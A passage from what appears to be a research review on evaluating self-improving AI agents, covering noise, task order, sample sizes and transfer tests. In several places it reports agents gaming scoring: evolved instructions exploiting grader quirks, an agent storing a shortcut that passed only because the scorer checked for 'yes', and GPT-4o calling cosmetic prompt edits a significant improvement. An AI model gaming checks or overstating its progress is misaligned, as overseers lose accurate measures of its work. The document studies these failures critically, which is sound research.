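Solved tasks cannot improve further, so they add zeros to the average. The agent also stopped work on a task as soon as it passed, so later rounds covered fewer and harder tasks. In the Sonnet runs that received test results, 113 of 275 still had failing tests before the second round and only 49 before the fourth. Among these unfinished runs, the share that improved in a round fell from 42% to 22%. For Haiku it fell from about 16% to 9%. Counting only unfinished runs removes the zeros, but the remaining tasks were still the harder ones.

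Gains in the best score so far also shrink when an agent learns nothing from one round to the next. If it has a 50% chance of solving a task at each independent attempt, its best score rises on average by 0.25 in the second round, 0.125 in the third and 0.0625 in the fourth. The agents that received no information about earlier attempts were making roughly independent attempts, and they did about as well as the others. With Haiku, they solved 44% of tasks (passing at least 60% of the tests), compared with 47% for agents given the previous patch and 49% for agents given both the patch and the test results. The experiment was too small to show that feedback makes no difference, because it had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

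Many later rounds left the score unchanged, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe those rounds as leaving the code unchanged too. But they measured test results and did not compare the patches from successive rounds. An agent that rewrote its whole patch but passed the same tests would have looked just as settled.

Their second dataset does record how much the code changed, though not how well it worked. It covers 401 sessions of AI-assisted work at a software company. Each session is a series of commits, or saved sets of changes, less than four hours apart. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of lines added and deleted fell as the session went on. In a curve fitted to the data, each commit is about 77% the size of the one before.

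In a comparison set of 9,395 sessions by programmers from before AI tools, commits also shrank, each to about 86% of the size of the one before. Programmers tend to make large changes first and polish afterwards, which would produce this pattern even without a fixed set of reachable edits. Commits shrank somewhat faster in the AI sessions, but that doesn't show that such a set exists, because the two groups come from different periods.

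Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to find the cause but have not run it. It would keep the model fixed and compare four scaffolds:

1. no tools;
2. the ability to run tests;
3. the ability to search the code as well;
4. the ability to write new tools and keep them for later rounds.

Every agent would work on the same tasks in every round, even after passing them, so the task set would not shrink and get harder. Besides the gain per round, the experiment would measure coverage, the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If the hypothesis is right, scaffolds that extend what the agent can solve should raise the level at which coverage flattens, and only an agent that keeps its own tools should raise that level during a run. If coverage is the same with all four scaffolds, these tools do not extend what the agent can solve. If gains shrink in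 the same way with every scaffold, ordinary editing habits would explain the data.

### Six models rewriting their own prompts

The coding experiment had an outside test suite, but in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), the model itself proposed changes, verified them and judged when to stop. Each run began with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. In each round, the model drafted a new prompt, tried it in test conversations, and either adopted it or declared that it had converged. Six models each ran three times under each of three instructions: to improve themselves, to make themselves happier, or to do whatever they liked. This gave 54 runs, normally limited to 20 rounds each.

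Stroganov also audited a sample of the changes adopted under the "improve" instruction. For each change, the same model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. The model, running with the old prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each. It saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

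| Model | Runs that declared convergence | Drafts rejected | Audit: new prompt better / old better / no consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 71.6% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 68.2% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 67% | 18.1% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 15.8% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 22% | 43.8% | not audited |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 3.6% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

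"Convergence" in this table means that the model chose to stop. The run then ended, so nobody saw whether another round would have changed the prompt. Models that rejected more drafts did not always stop more often. The two Claude models rejected the most and always stopped, but Gemini rejected far more than Grok and stopped much less often. Stopping also depended on the instruction. Grok did not stop in any of its three "improve" runs, which a technical limit cut off after 18 or 19 rounds, but it stopped in all six runs under the other two instructions.

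Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's "improve" runs to 101 rounds to see whether it would eventually stop, and it never did. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words for most of the run, but the wording kept changing. In GPT-4o's "improve" runs, about 30% of the distinct words in a typical new prompt were not in the previous one. Between rounds 49 and 50, the model kept the same eight sections but replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering", and described the result as a significant improvement.

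The audit found no consistent preference in GPT-4o's 20 comparisons, because the judge's choice always depended on which answer came first. The loop may be rewriting its prompt without changing its behaviour, but a judge this biased could easily miss a real difference. GPT-5.1's results are more worrying, because its judge preferred the old prompt more than twice as often as the new one. Its prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often found the later answers wordier and less concrete.

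Opus did better, though five of its seven wins came from comparing its first prompt with no prompt. Only six comparisons tested later changes by the two Claude models. The changed prompt was better in two, worse in two, and neither prompt was consistently preferred in the other two. The audit therefore gives little reason to think that further rounds would have helped these models, but it cannot show that they stopped at the best available prompt.

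Two other models show why it is not enough to compare each version with the one before. In Grok's "improve" runs, successive prompts soon became nearly identical, and one update added only the words "health literacy". Yet in one of those runs, the prompt grew from 78 words to 212 over 18 rounds. In one of its "happier" runs, Gemini adopted a very different persona almost every round, but some personas recurred. It called itself the Gardener or a close variant in rounds 5, 11, 15 and 20, and the Weaver in rounds 10, 14 and 19, each time criticising the previous persona. A chart of round-to-round change would wrongly suggest that Grok had settled and that Gemini kept producing new personas.

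Some values did stay stable. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first prompt onwards. But Stroganov measured these values in the text of the prompts, and the word "honesty" can stay in a prompt while the model's behaviour changes. There were also only three runs per combination, so one different outcome moves a rate by 33 percentage points. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the convergence rates may not hold for newer ones.

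### Self-critique without outside feedback

A model can also appear to settle because it receives no new information. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) asked three small models to improve their own answers ten times in a row, across 144 sequences of arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. Half the sequences included no outside information, while the other half included one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a factual check.

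Without the check, the average edit distance between successive answers (the amount of editing needed to turn one into the next, scaled for length) fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. Accuracy on the arithmetic and code tasks stayed the same or fell slightly. Sequences that began with a wrong answer tended to settle on a wrong answer.

After the outside check, the answers changed 28% more than in the round before it, so they had not stopped changing for good. Edit distance doesn't measure whether they became more accurate. The models revised answers rather than themselves, so the experiment is a simplified version of a self-improvement loop.

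The results also show how much the number and timing of plateaus depend on the definition. DeVilling counted a sequence as having reached a plateau once the average change over three rounds fell below 0.05. By that rule, 9 of the 24 GPT-4o-mini sequences without a check reached one, typically in round five. With a threshold of 0.02, only four did, typically in round eight. A team should therefore choose its threshold before the run, based on how much two runs of the same version differ.

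Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Huang and others that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. They also describe a translation study across nine models in which repeated revision mainly improved fluency and style, and moved the text towards what the revising model would have written anyway. Such a loop can settle on the kind of text the model tends to produce, whether or not it is correct.

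### The restart test

All the measurements so far come from watching a loop run, but testing its stability requires disturbing it. The test has two parts. The tasks, verifier, adoption rule and underlying model should stay the same throughout.

1. Run the loop from several starting points, such as the original system, a version with a different design and a deliberately weakened version. Run several copies from each.
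2. Compare how the final systems behave on the probe tasks. If systems from different starting points disagree no more than systems from the same one, the starting point has made no visible difference.
3. Make two copies of a settled system and disturb one of them. For example, delete part of its memory, restore an old version of one tool or reverse a few edits to its prompt. Check that this changes its behaviour, since otherwise there is nothing to recover from.
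4. Resume the loop on both copies, and after each round measure how often they disagree.
5. Repeat with other disturbances, both small and large.

Suppose two undisturbed copies disagree on 4% of tasks by chance. Immediately after the disturbance, the two copies disagree on 24%, then on 14%, 9% and 6.5% over the next three rounds. The excess over chance falls from 20 points to 10, 5 and 2.5. The loop removes about half of the disturbance per round, which gives a rough estimate of 0.5 for its contraction factor near that point.

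The disturbed copy may also stay as the disturbance left it, either because the adoption rule rejects every change or because the loop has many fixed points and does not favour any of them. If the copy recovers its old score with different behaviour, the verifier accepts several end points. If it ends up with a higher score than before, the original system had settled below the best score it could reach.

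If the loop keeps an archive of old versions, it may retrieve the deleted component from there. That counts as recovery if the archive will be available in normal use, but it does not show that the loop could rediscover the component. Running the test with and without the archive distinguishes retrieval from rediscovery.

The first step uses several copies from each starting point because early differences can lead to different end points, as with the agent and its fifty tests. In *AgentGA* (2026), which describes an evolutionary search for programs written by coding agents, the difference can be as small as which file an agent happens to read first. A team with only one run from each starting point could mistake the effect of such a difference for an effect of the starting point.

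Even if every run ends at the same point, the runs may share a weakness. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 agents (two Claude models, three kinds of feedback and five runs of each combination) on 55 tasks. There was at least one task on which every agent failed, and 23 on which more than half did. Restarting the loop with the same model can reproduce the same blind spots, so it is worth adding a run with a different model.

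The closest evidence on end points comes from Stroganov, who checked which of 14 groups of value-related words appeared in each final prompt. The overlap between two prompts is the number of groups found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. It averaged 0.59 for two runs of the same model and 0.48 for two runs of different models, a much larger difference than chance would produce. Runs of the same model end up mentioning somewhat similar values.

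The similarity of the end points does not show that they are independent of the starting point, because all 54 runs began with the same empty prompt. In 23 of them, the "end point" was only the prompt in use when the run hit a limit. The similarity may also come from the underlying model rather than the loop. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values directly, with no self-written prompt, each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers.

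Stroganov, DeVilling, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did not disturb a settled system and then resume the loop to see whether its behaviour returned. The algebra guarantees a return for the regression loop that Yi and colleagues analysed, but the three experiments did not test stability in agents that rewrite their own prompts or code.

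## Separating real gains from noise and lucky task order

A loop that has settled may still be no better than the system it started from. A single run can't show whether it has improved, because an agent's score varies between runs on the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents without any self-improvement. They ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and sampling setting ten times each on the 500 GitHub issues of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model choose the same words every time, did not remove the variation. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and went on to different solutions.

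### How a memory amplifies chance

When an agent attempts each task afresh, good and bad luck partly cancel. If it has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 independent tasks, the standard deviation of its score is 5 percentage points. With 10,000 tasks, it is 0.5 percentage points.

A memory lets early tasks affect later ones. Suppose early luck determines whether the agent stores a helpful note, which raises its success rate on later tasks to 55%, or a misleading one, which lowers it to 45%. If both are equally likely, the average score is still 50%, but the standard deviation of a run's score over 100 tasks rises to about 7 points. Over 10,000 tasks it is still about 5, because each run keeps using whichever note it stored, so averaging out this kind of luck takes more runs rather than more tasks.

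Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, describe an agent that answers questions with an online map. The map's route page sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated straight-line distances with the haversine formula. One task asked whether a car could reach Duquesne University from Pittsburgh airport within an hour. The agent estimated 20 to 40 minutes and passed, because the scoring rule only checked for the word "yes". It then stored a note recommending the haversine method. Chance seemed to determine when such a note first appeared in a run, and the earlier the agent stored it, the more often it used the method later.

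### Two memory methods, run again

Ye and colleagues re-evaluated two methods that leave the model's weights fixed. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) records reusable steps from successful attempts and shows the agent all of them on later tasks. ReasoningBank stores short lessons from both successes and failures and retrieves the most relevant ones.

The main experiments used GPT-5-mini on three collections of web-browsing tasks: WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also involve images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). Each method went through each collection three times in the default order. After every task, the memory writer received the true pass or fail result. This was better feedback than in earlier studies, which relied on a language-model judge.

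The collections cover 12 domains, such as shopping and maps, and allow 24 comparisons between a memory method and the same agent without memory. The standard deviation across runs was higher with memory in 17 of the 24 comparisons, and more than 50% higher in 11. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank.

Three runs give a very rough standard deviation, however. If memory had no effect, the spread would still appear to rise in about 12 of 24 comparisons, and by more than 50% in about 7. A count of 17 or more would occur about 3% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but they are not, because both methods share a baseline. The appendix weakens the case further. Across six WebArena domains and two task orders, ReasoningBank increased the spread in 8 of 12 comparisons with GPT-5-mini, 7 of 12 with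 GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A third method, which stores memory in files, increased it in 10 of 16 comparisons on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a set of office tasks. Memory can amplify chance differences, but these results do not show that it usually does.

On WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the average pass rate only slightly, from 54.8% to 56.3%, while AWM lowered it to 54.1%. A Welch's t-test, which compares two averages whose spreads may differ, gave *p* = 0.23 for ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points, so a memory with no effect would produce a difference at least that large in 23% of such experiments. With three more runs of each system, the gain was 1.4 points and *p* fell to 0.07. The gain may be real, but six runs are too few to establish it.

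The average also hides large differences between domains. In the first three runs, ReasoningBank gained 7.0 points on shopping tasks and lost 4.6 on map tasks. Its developers had reported a much larger overall gain, from 46.7% to 53.9%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 684 of the tasks. Ye and colleagues used the same model with a different scaffold on all 812 tasks and measured a rise from 49.0% to 51.0%.

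### The hidden easy-to-hard order

By default, WebArena orders its tasks by ID number, and the early tasks tend to be easier. In two of the three sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory passed about 75% of the first tasks but fewer than 40% of those after number 150. An agent with memory can therefore collect successful examples before it reaches the harder tasks. To test whether this mattered, Ye and colleagues shuffled the WebArena and VisualWebArena tasks in two ways and ran each order three times. The agent without memory treats every task separately, so order does not affect its expected score.

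| Pass rate, % | No memory | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, AWM | 54.8 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, AWM | 54.9 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |

On WebArena, shuffling the tasks turned ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points into an average loss of 4.5. This loss is much harder to attribute to chance than the disputed gain, because it is about three times as large and appears in both shuffled orders. With one shuffled order, GPT-OSS-120B also scored below its no-memory result (37.0% versus 40.6%), as did Gemini 2.5 Pro (48.0% versus 49.0%). On VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank did slightly better in the shuffled orders.

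The experiment does not prove that an easy start caused the difference. Shuffling also separates similar tasks if they were next to each other in the default order, and Ye and colleagues did not try a hard-to-easy order. *Evo-Memory* (2025) tested both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy orders. Its ReMem agent performed well in both, with success rates of up to 94% when hard tasks came first.

Other methods may depend less on order. In *EASE* (2026), an agent that curates its own skills scored between 54.2% and 57.5% across six orders of the same 120 household tasks, a difference of four tasks. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) reports that scores varied less with task order when a controller could reject memory updates instead of storing every one.

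Ye and colleagues read samples of ReasoningBank's memories to find out what was going wrong. Many recommended actions that were impossible in the test environment. The agent could only use a browser, but its memories often suggested calling a website's programming interface (API). Others recommended asking the user for confirmation, which could leave the agent waiting for a reply until time ran out. ReasoningBank's instructions to the memory writer never mentioned these limits. Faulty scoring also produced bad lessons. In one task, the agent correctly answered "$0.00", failed because the scorer required "0", and stored advice to look for purchases under other accounts.

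Ye and colleagues then gave the memory writer the scoring rules, a record of which browser actions had failed, and instructions to avoid impossible strategies. These changes raised ReasoningBank's pass rate by 2.9 points in the first shuffled order and 1.1 in the second. Ye and colleagues report that this closed 31% of the loss, apparently measured from the default-order score, since the rounded averages give 33% from that baseline and 44% from the score of the agent without memory. ReasoningBank still did worse than the agent without memory in both shuffled orders. Its notes remain a plausible cause of part of the loss, though a deployed agent would rarely have scoring rules to learn from.

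### How many runs a small gain needs

Suppose a team compares a self-improved system with its starting system and runs each *N* times. These two sets of runs are the *arms* of the comparison. If scores within an arm have standard deviation σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*N*). A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a difference once it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true gain Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors higher. Setting Δ = (1.96 + 0.84)σ√(2/*N*) and solving for *N* gives

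*N* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ².

Detecting a gain of 1.5 points when the standard deviation is 2 takes 2 × 7.85 × 4/2.25, or about 28 runs per arm. If the standard deviation is 3, it takes about 63. With three runs per arm and a standard deviation of 2, the chance of detecting the gain is only about 15%. Small comparisons can also rank systems in the wrong order. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the weaker of two agent-and-model pairings came out ahead in 28 to 44% of all possible draws of three runs each.

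The formula assumes that the averages follow a normal distribution and that σ is known. Estimating σ from the same runs, as a real test does, adds about one run per arm. A poor initial estimate of σ matters far more. With three runs, the 95% interval for a standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to six times it, so if the estimate is 2 points, the test could need anywhere from 8 runs per arm to more than 1,000. With ten runs, the interval narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

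The two *p*-values reported by Ye and colleagues imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 to 1.3 points for WebArena as a whole. With that standard deviation, 9 to 12 runs per arm would be enough to detect a 1.5-point difference. Ye and colleagues put the cost of one WebArena run with GPT-5-mini at about $25, so even 28 runs per arm would cost about $1,400 in total.

For loops that produce a finished system, it helps to split the variance in two. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but replaces σ² with τ² + σ², where τ measures how much the final systems differ in quality and σ measures how much one system's score varies when it is tested again. Testing each final system *m* times reduces the second part to σ²/*m* and leaves the first unchanged. If τ = 1 and σ = 3, detecting a difference of 1.5 points takes 70 runs per arm with one test per system,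 but only 14 with nine. If τ = 3 and σ = 1, nine tests per system reduce the number of runs only from 70 to 64, so the team has to run the loop more times.

Pairing runs can also lower the number. Each pair shares whatever affects both arms, such as the task order or the version of the underlying model, and the team analyses the difference within each pair. If the paired scores have correlation ρ, the variance of that difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so the number of pairs is the earlier *N* multiplied by 1 − ρ:

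| Standard deviation | Runs per arm, unpaired | Pairs if ρ = 0.5 | Pairs if ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 28 | 14 | 7 |
| 3 points | 63 | 32 | 16 |

Because these numbers are small, having to estimate the spread adds about two pairs to each. The same method works for a single update, with the old and new versions attempting the same tasks.

Pairing cancels only the noise that both arms share. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) attributes a standard deviation of 1.8 points to task order and 1.1 to the model's random sampling on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. If the two sources are independent, detecting a 1.5-point difference takes 32 unpaired runs per arm. If two memory methods respond to every order in the same way, pairing their runs by order reduces this to nine pairs. But pairing by order doesn't help when one agent has no memory, because order affects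 only the other agent.

Subtracting a control's score change can add noise. *Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three text-update methods with an unchanged agent that repeatedly took the same 40 coding tests. With DeepSeek v4 Pro, the unchanged agent lost 7.5, 2.5 and 10 points between its first and last tests under three random seeds. The nine runs with updates gained 4.4 points on average, and subtracting the control's score changes raised this to 11.1. The subtraction corrects for any shared cause that lowered all the scores, such as a change in the hosted model, but it overstates the improvement if the unchanged agent merely had bad luck.

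Li and colleagues counted a gain as real when it exceeded the range of the unchanged agent's four scores. Seven of the nine DeepSeek runs passed, but only three of 15 comparable runs with two other models did. If scores vary independently, a useless update can easily pass by chance, because the standard deviation of its adjusted gain is about as large as the average range.

### Which gains have held up

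In the largest replication, Zeng and colleagues ran seven methods on four benchmarks, for a total of 1,030 runs. They also collected 171 results from nine papers, in which the proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Only six of these results averaged more than one run of the loop, and none reported a variance. Detecting a 3.4-point lead takes about 5 runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If four methods are each run once on Terminal-Bench, the best one comes first only 33% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

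The same noise makes the loop's adoption rule unreliable. Zeng and colleagues tested several selection rules for picking the better of two sets of written instructions on Terminal-Bench, and none did better than chance. Better instructions did exist, and keeping the best of 100 candidates for each task raised the estimated success rate from 49.2% to 61.8%. However, about three quarters of that rise would have appeared even if all the candidates had been equally good. A team that reports the score it used to choose the winner therefore overstates the gain, and it needs fresh runs to measure the real gain.

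Some reported gains were far too large to be noise but still did not reflect better performance. More runs would only have made these gains look more certain. For 27 combinations of model and benchmark, Zeng and colleagues added one sentence from the evolved instructions to the starting system. This recovered a median of 90% of the reported gain, typically by exploiting a quirk of the scoring, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After they repaired the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

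*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory and scaffold methods on six benchmarks, with three shuffled task orders, and found mixed results. ReasoningBank gained 2.8 points on average with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.4 with Claude Opus 4.7, but lost 1.1 with GPT-5.4, so shuffling the tasks does not always make the method harmful. However, the agents without memory appear to have had only one run each, on 50 tasks per benchmark. All five methods are compared with these runs, so one unlucky run could make every method look a point or two better than it is.

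Stronger evidence of real gains comes from other methods:

- *M$^\star$* (2026) evolves a separate memory program for each kind of task. In five independent runs on each of three benchmarks, it beat the strongest fixed alternative 14 times out of 15.
- *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) improves an agent's scaffold and its scoring criteria together. Over three runs on office-type tasks kept out of the loop, its method averaged 50.0%, compared with 38.0% for the starting agent, and both had a standard deviation of 2.0. A gain of six standard deviations does not need dozens of runs.
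- *RRSI* (2026) repeated its whole search for a better scaffold, and the two final systems differed by at most 1.8 points on any of nine task sets. Two searches are still too few to estimate the spread well.

The developers ran all three tests themselves, and each covers a limited set of tasks. The tests show that a self-improvement loop can produce a repeatable gain. They do not conflict with the poor results for AWM and ReasoningBank, which are different methods.

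### What a report should contain

A report should include how many times the team ran the loop from the beginning and each run's score, or at least the standard deviation and a confidence interval for the gain. Retesting one final system many times does not count as several runs.

The runs should also cover several task orders, with a separate average for each. With the ALFWorld figures above, twelve runs in twelve different orders give an average with a standard error of 0.6 points. Six runs in each of two orders raise the standard error to 1.3 points, because the average then depends heavily on which two orders the team picked. Two runs in each of six orders give a standard error of 0.8 points and also let the team separate the effect of order from other variation. The two shuffled orders on WebArena show that order can hurt performance, but two orders are too few to give more than a rough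 estimate of the average harm.

The starting system needs as many runs as the improved one, on the same tasks and with the same compute. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) points out that an agent that answers once, then criticises and rewrites its answer three times, makes seven model calls, so it should be compared with a majority vote over seven independent answers. With small models, two well-known self-correction methods, Self-Refine and Reflexion, did worse than repeated sampling in this kind of comparison.

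The same problem arises when a loop searches for better programs. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), each method had a $20 budget for each of nine problems, and a simple sampling method matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on most of them. The budget should therefore include the calls that produce rejected candidates. Builders who claim that a system has also become better at improving itself should give the old and new improvers the same starting material and budget. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) found that only 15% of the improver comparisons it examined did so.

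Finally, the report should include the improved agent's score without its learned memory. If the score stays the same, the memory did not produce the gain. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) runs this test and also compares the agent with one that went through the same tasks without learning.

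## Testing the improved system on changed tasks

A gain that appears in every rerun may still depend on the particular tasks the loop used. To find out, a team tests both the improved system and the starting system on changed versions of those tasks. Starting with small changes helps because a failure then has fewer possible causes.

### Six kinds of change

| Change | Example | What a failure suggests |
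|---|---|---|
| Reworded tasks | The same bug report in different words | The system relies on particular phrases |
| Same tasks with new numbers | A train travels 340 km instead of 300 km | It has stored answers, or uses a method that works only for some values |
| New tasks of the same kind | Bug reports that the loop never used | The improvements fit the loop's own task list |
| New domain | Spreadsheets instead of bug reports | What the system learned is specific to the old domain |
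| Changed tools | A file editor with different commands | The scaffold or memory depends on details of the old tools |
| Different underlying model | The same scaffold with another company's model | The scaffold compensates for weaknesses of the old model |

The order is rough, since switching to a slightly newer model may matter less than moving to a new domain. Teams should also make one change at a time where they can, because if an agent fails in a new domain with new tools, they cannot tell which change caused the failure.

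New numbers can make a problem harder by accident. Multiplying 23 by 37 is harder than multiplying 20 by 30, so a lower score on the first does not prove that the system had memorised the second. If the starting system's score falls as much, the new numbers are probably harder.

Rewording tasks can change which ones a system solves without changing its total score. Suppose a system solves 62 of 100 tasks with each wording, but solves ten tasks only with the first wording and ten others only with the second. That makes 20 changed results. If two runs with identical wording differed on 8 tasks, about 12 of the 20 changes would be due to the wording.

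*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* measures such flips in language models that extract information from patient records, changing the instructions while keeping the records the same. Higher accuracy did not guarantee stable answers, and some models whose confidence seemed to match their accuracy were still fragile. Flips became less frequent when a prompt-optimising loop included stability in its score. However, the flip rate then becomes part of the verifier, so an outside evaluation needs kinds of rewording that the loop never used.

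### Retained gain

Suppose the starting system scores 50 on the original tasks and the improved system scores 62. On the changed tasks, they score 44 and 47. The *retained gain* is the improvement on the changed tasks divided by the improvement on the original ones:

retained gain = (47 − 44)/(62 − 50) = 3/12 = 25%.

The improved system's own score, its level, fell by 15 points. That fall has two parts:

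62 − 47 = (50 − 44) + (12 − 3) = 6 + 9.

The starting system lost 6 points, which measures how much harder the changed tasks are for a system that never went through the loop. The other 9 points that the improved system lost are the part of its gain that did not carry over.

Someone deciding whether to use the system on the changed tasks needs to know the level, because 47 may be too low no matter how much of the gain survived. The retained gain is needed to judge whether the loop taught the system anything general. The two measures can move in opposite directions, or one can change while the other stays the same. If the changed tasks were easier and the systems scored 80 and 83, the improved system's level would rise by 21 points while the retained gain stayed at 25%.

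The ratio is unreliable when the original gain is small. Suppose each of the four scores has an independent standard error of 1 point. In the example above, the 95% interval for the retained gain runs from about 1% to 49%. If the original gain were 3 points and the changed gain 0.75, the ratio would still be 25%, but the interval would run from −70% to 120%.

Retained gain can also be low because the starting system already scores near the maximum on the changed tasks. If it scores 95, the improved system can gain at most 5 points, so the retained gain cannot exceed 42%. The share of failures removed is then a better measure. In the original example, the loop removed 12 of 50 failures per hundred tasks, or 24%. Removing the same share on the changed tasks would raise the score only from 95 to 96.2, a retained gain of 10%.

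Much harder tasks have a similar effect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, represent a coding agent as *L* components, *d* of which are faulty. A task needs *k* of these components, and the agent solves it only if all *k* work. With components drawn independently, the chance of success is

((*L* − *d*)/*L*)^*k*.

Suppose a loop cuts the share of faulty components from 20% to 10%. On tasks that need three components, the success rate rises from 51% to 73%. On tasks that need twenty, it rises from 1% to 12%. The system retains only about half of its percentage-point gain on the harder tasks, even though every repair still works.

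The gain on the original tasks also has to be measured with fresh runs. If luck raised the score used to select the improved system, that part of the gain will disappear on a new test, and the drop will look like a failure to transfer.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The best-known transfer tests come from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system (the DGM) built to rewrite its own scaffold. The DGM keeps an archive of agents, picks one that scores well and has few descendants, and has it change its own code. It then tests the new version on coding tasks.

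The loop uses a separate model to suggest improvements. This model reads the log of a failed task and can see the official tests that the agent failed, so it could suggest code that works only for those tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues read the logs and the changes and found no sign of this, but transfer tests give stronger evidence because they score the agent on other tasks.

The loop ran for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent's model, and for another 80 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, with o3-mini. The retained gains below are calculated from the reported scores, as percentages of the gain on the loop's own tasks and model.

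| Test | Start, % | Improved, % | Gain, points | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Loop run on SWE-bench* | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 | |
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | 40.5 | 135% |
| SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | 10.0 | 33% |
| Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 | 14.7 | 49% |
| *Loop run on 50 Polyglot tasks* | 14.0 | 38.0 | 24.0 | |
| All of Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 | 16.5 | 69% |
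| All of Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 | 1.3 | 5% |
| All of Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 | 1.2 | 5% |
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 | 4.5 | 19% |

The smallest change in the table is from 50 Polyglot tasks to the full set of 225, where about two thirds of the gain remained. That fraction overstates how much of the gain carried over to new tasks, because the full set includes the original 50. If both agents scored the same on those 50 tasks as before, the gain on the other 175 was about 14 points, or 60% of the original. The missing 40% is probably part luck in picking the winner and part real loss, but these scores aren't enough to separate the two.

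Changing the model gave very uneven results. The agent from the SWE-bench run gained more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model it had evolved with, but only a third as much with o3-mini. The agent from the Polyglot run gained only 1.2 or 1.3 points with either Claude model, about three tasks out of 225, which is too small a difference to tell from run-to-run variation. Zhang, Hu and colleagues interpret the Polyglot figures as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but they are very weak evidence for that claim.

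One possible explanation is that the Polyglot run fixed problems that o3-mini had and the Claude models did not. With the starting scaffold, o3-mini solved 14.2% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.0%. The loop raised o3-mini's score to 30.7%, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's starting score.

Agents transferred better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than in the other direction. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent evolved there. This comparison is more informative than the retained gain of 49%, because points on different benchmarks are not equivalent. The agent from the Polyglot run gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 from direct optimisation. The starting scores match those of each benchmark's usual model, so these tests apparently changed the model as well as the tasks.

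The loop's changes help explain why some gains transferred. The SWE-bench run gave the agent a tool that could edit a few lines, where the old one could only overwrite whole files. It also had the agent make several attempts and choose the best. Neither change is specific to SWE-bench. Polyglot exercises mostly involve writing a single file, so a loop that runs only on Polyglot gains less from improving how an agent edits a large project.

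Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version of the loop on Python tasks alone. The resulting agent did slightly better in Python than an agent evolved on all the languages, and somewhat worse in the other languages. It still did far better than the starting agent in those other languages, which the loop had never used.

### Later versions and misleading baselines

The DGM can change how an agent solves tasks, but people wrote the procedure that suggests improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system rewrite that procedure too. They ran each method five times and reported medians, which makes their results more reliable than those from a single run.

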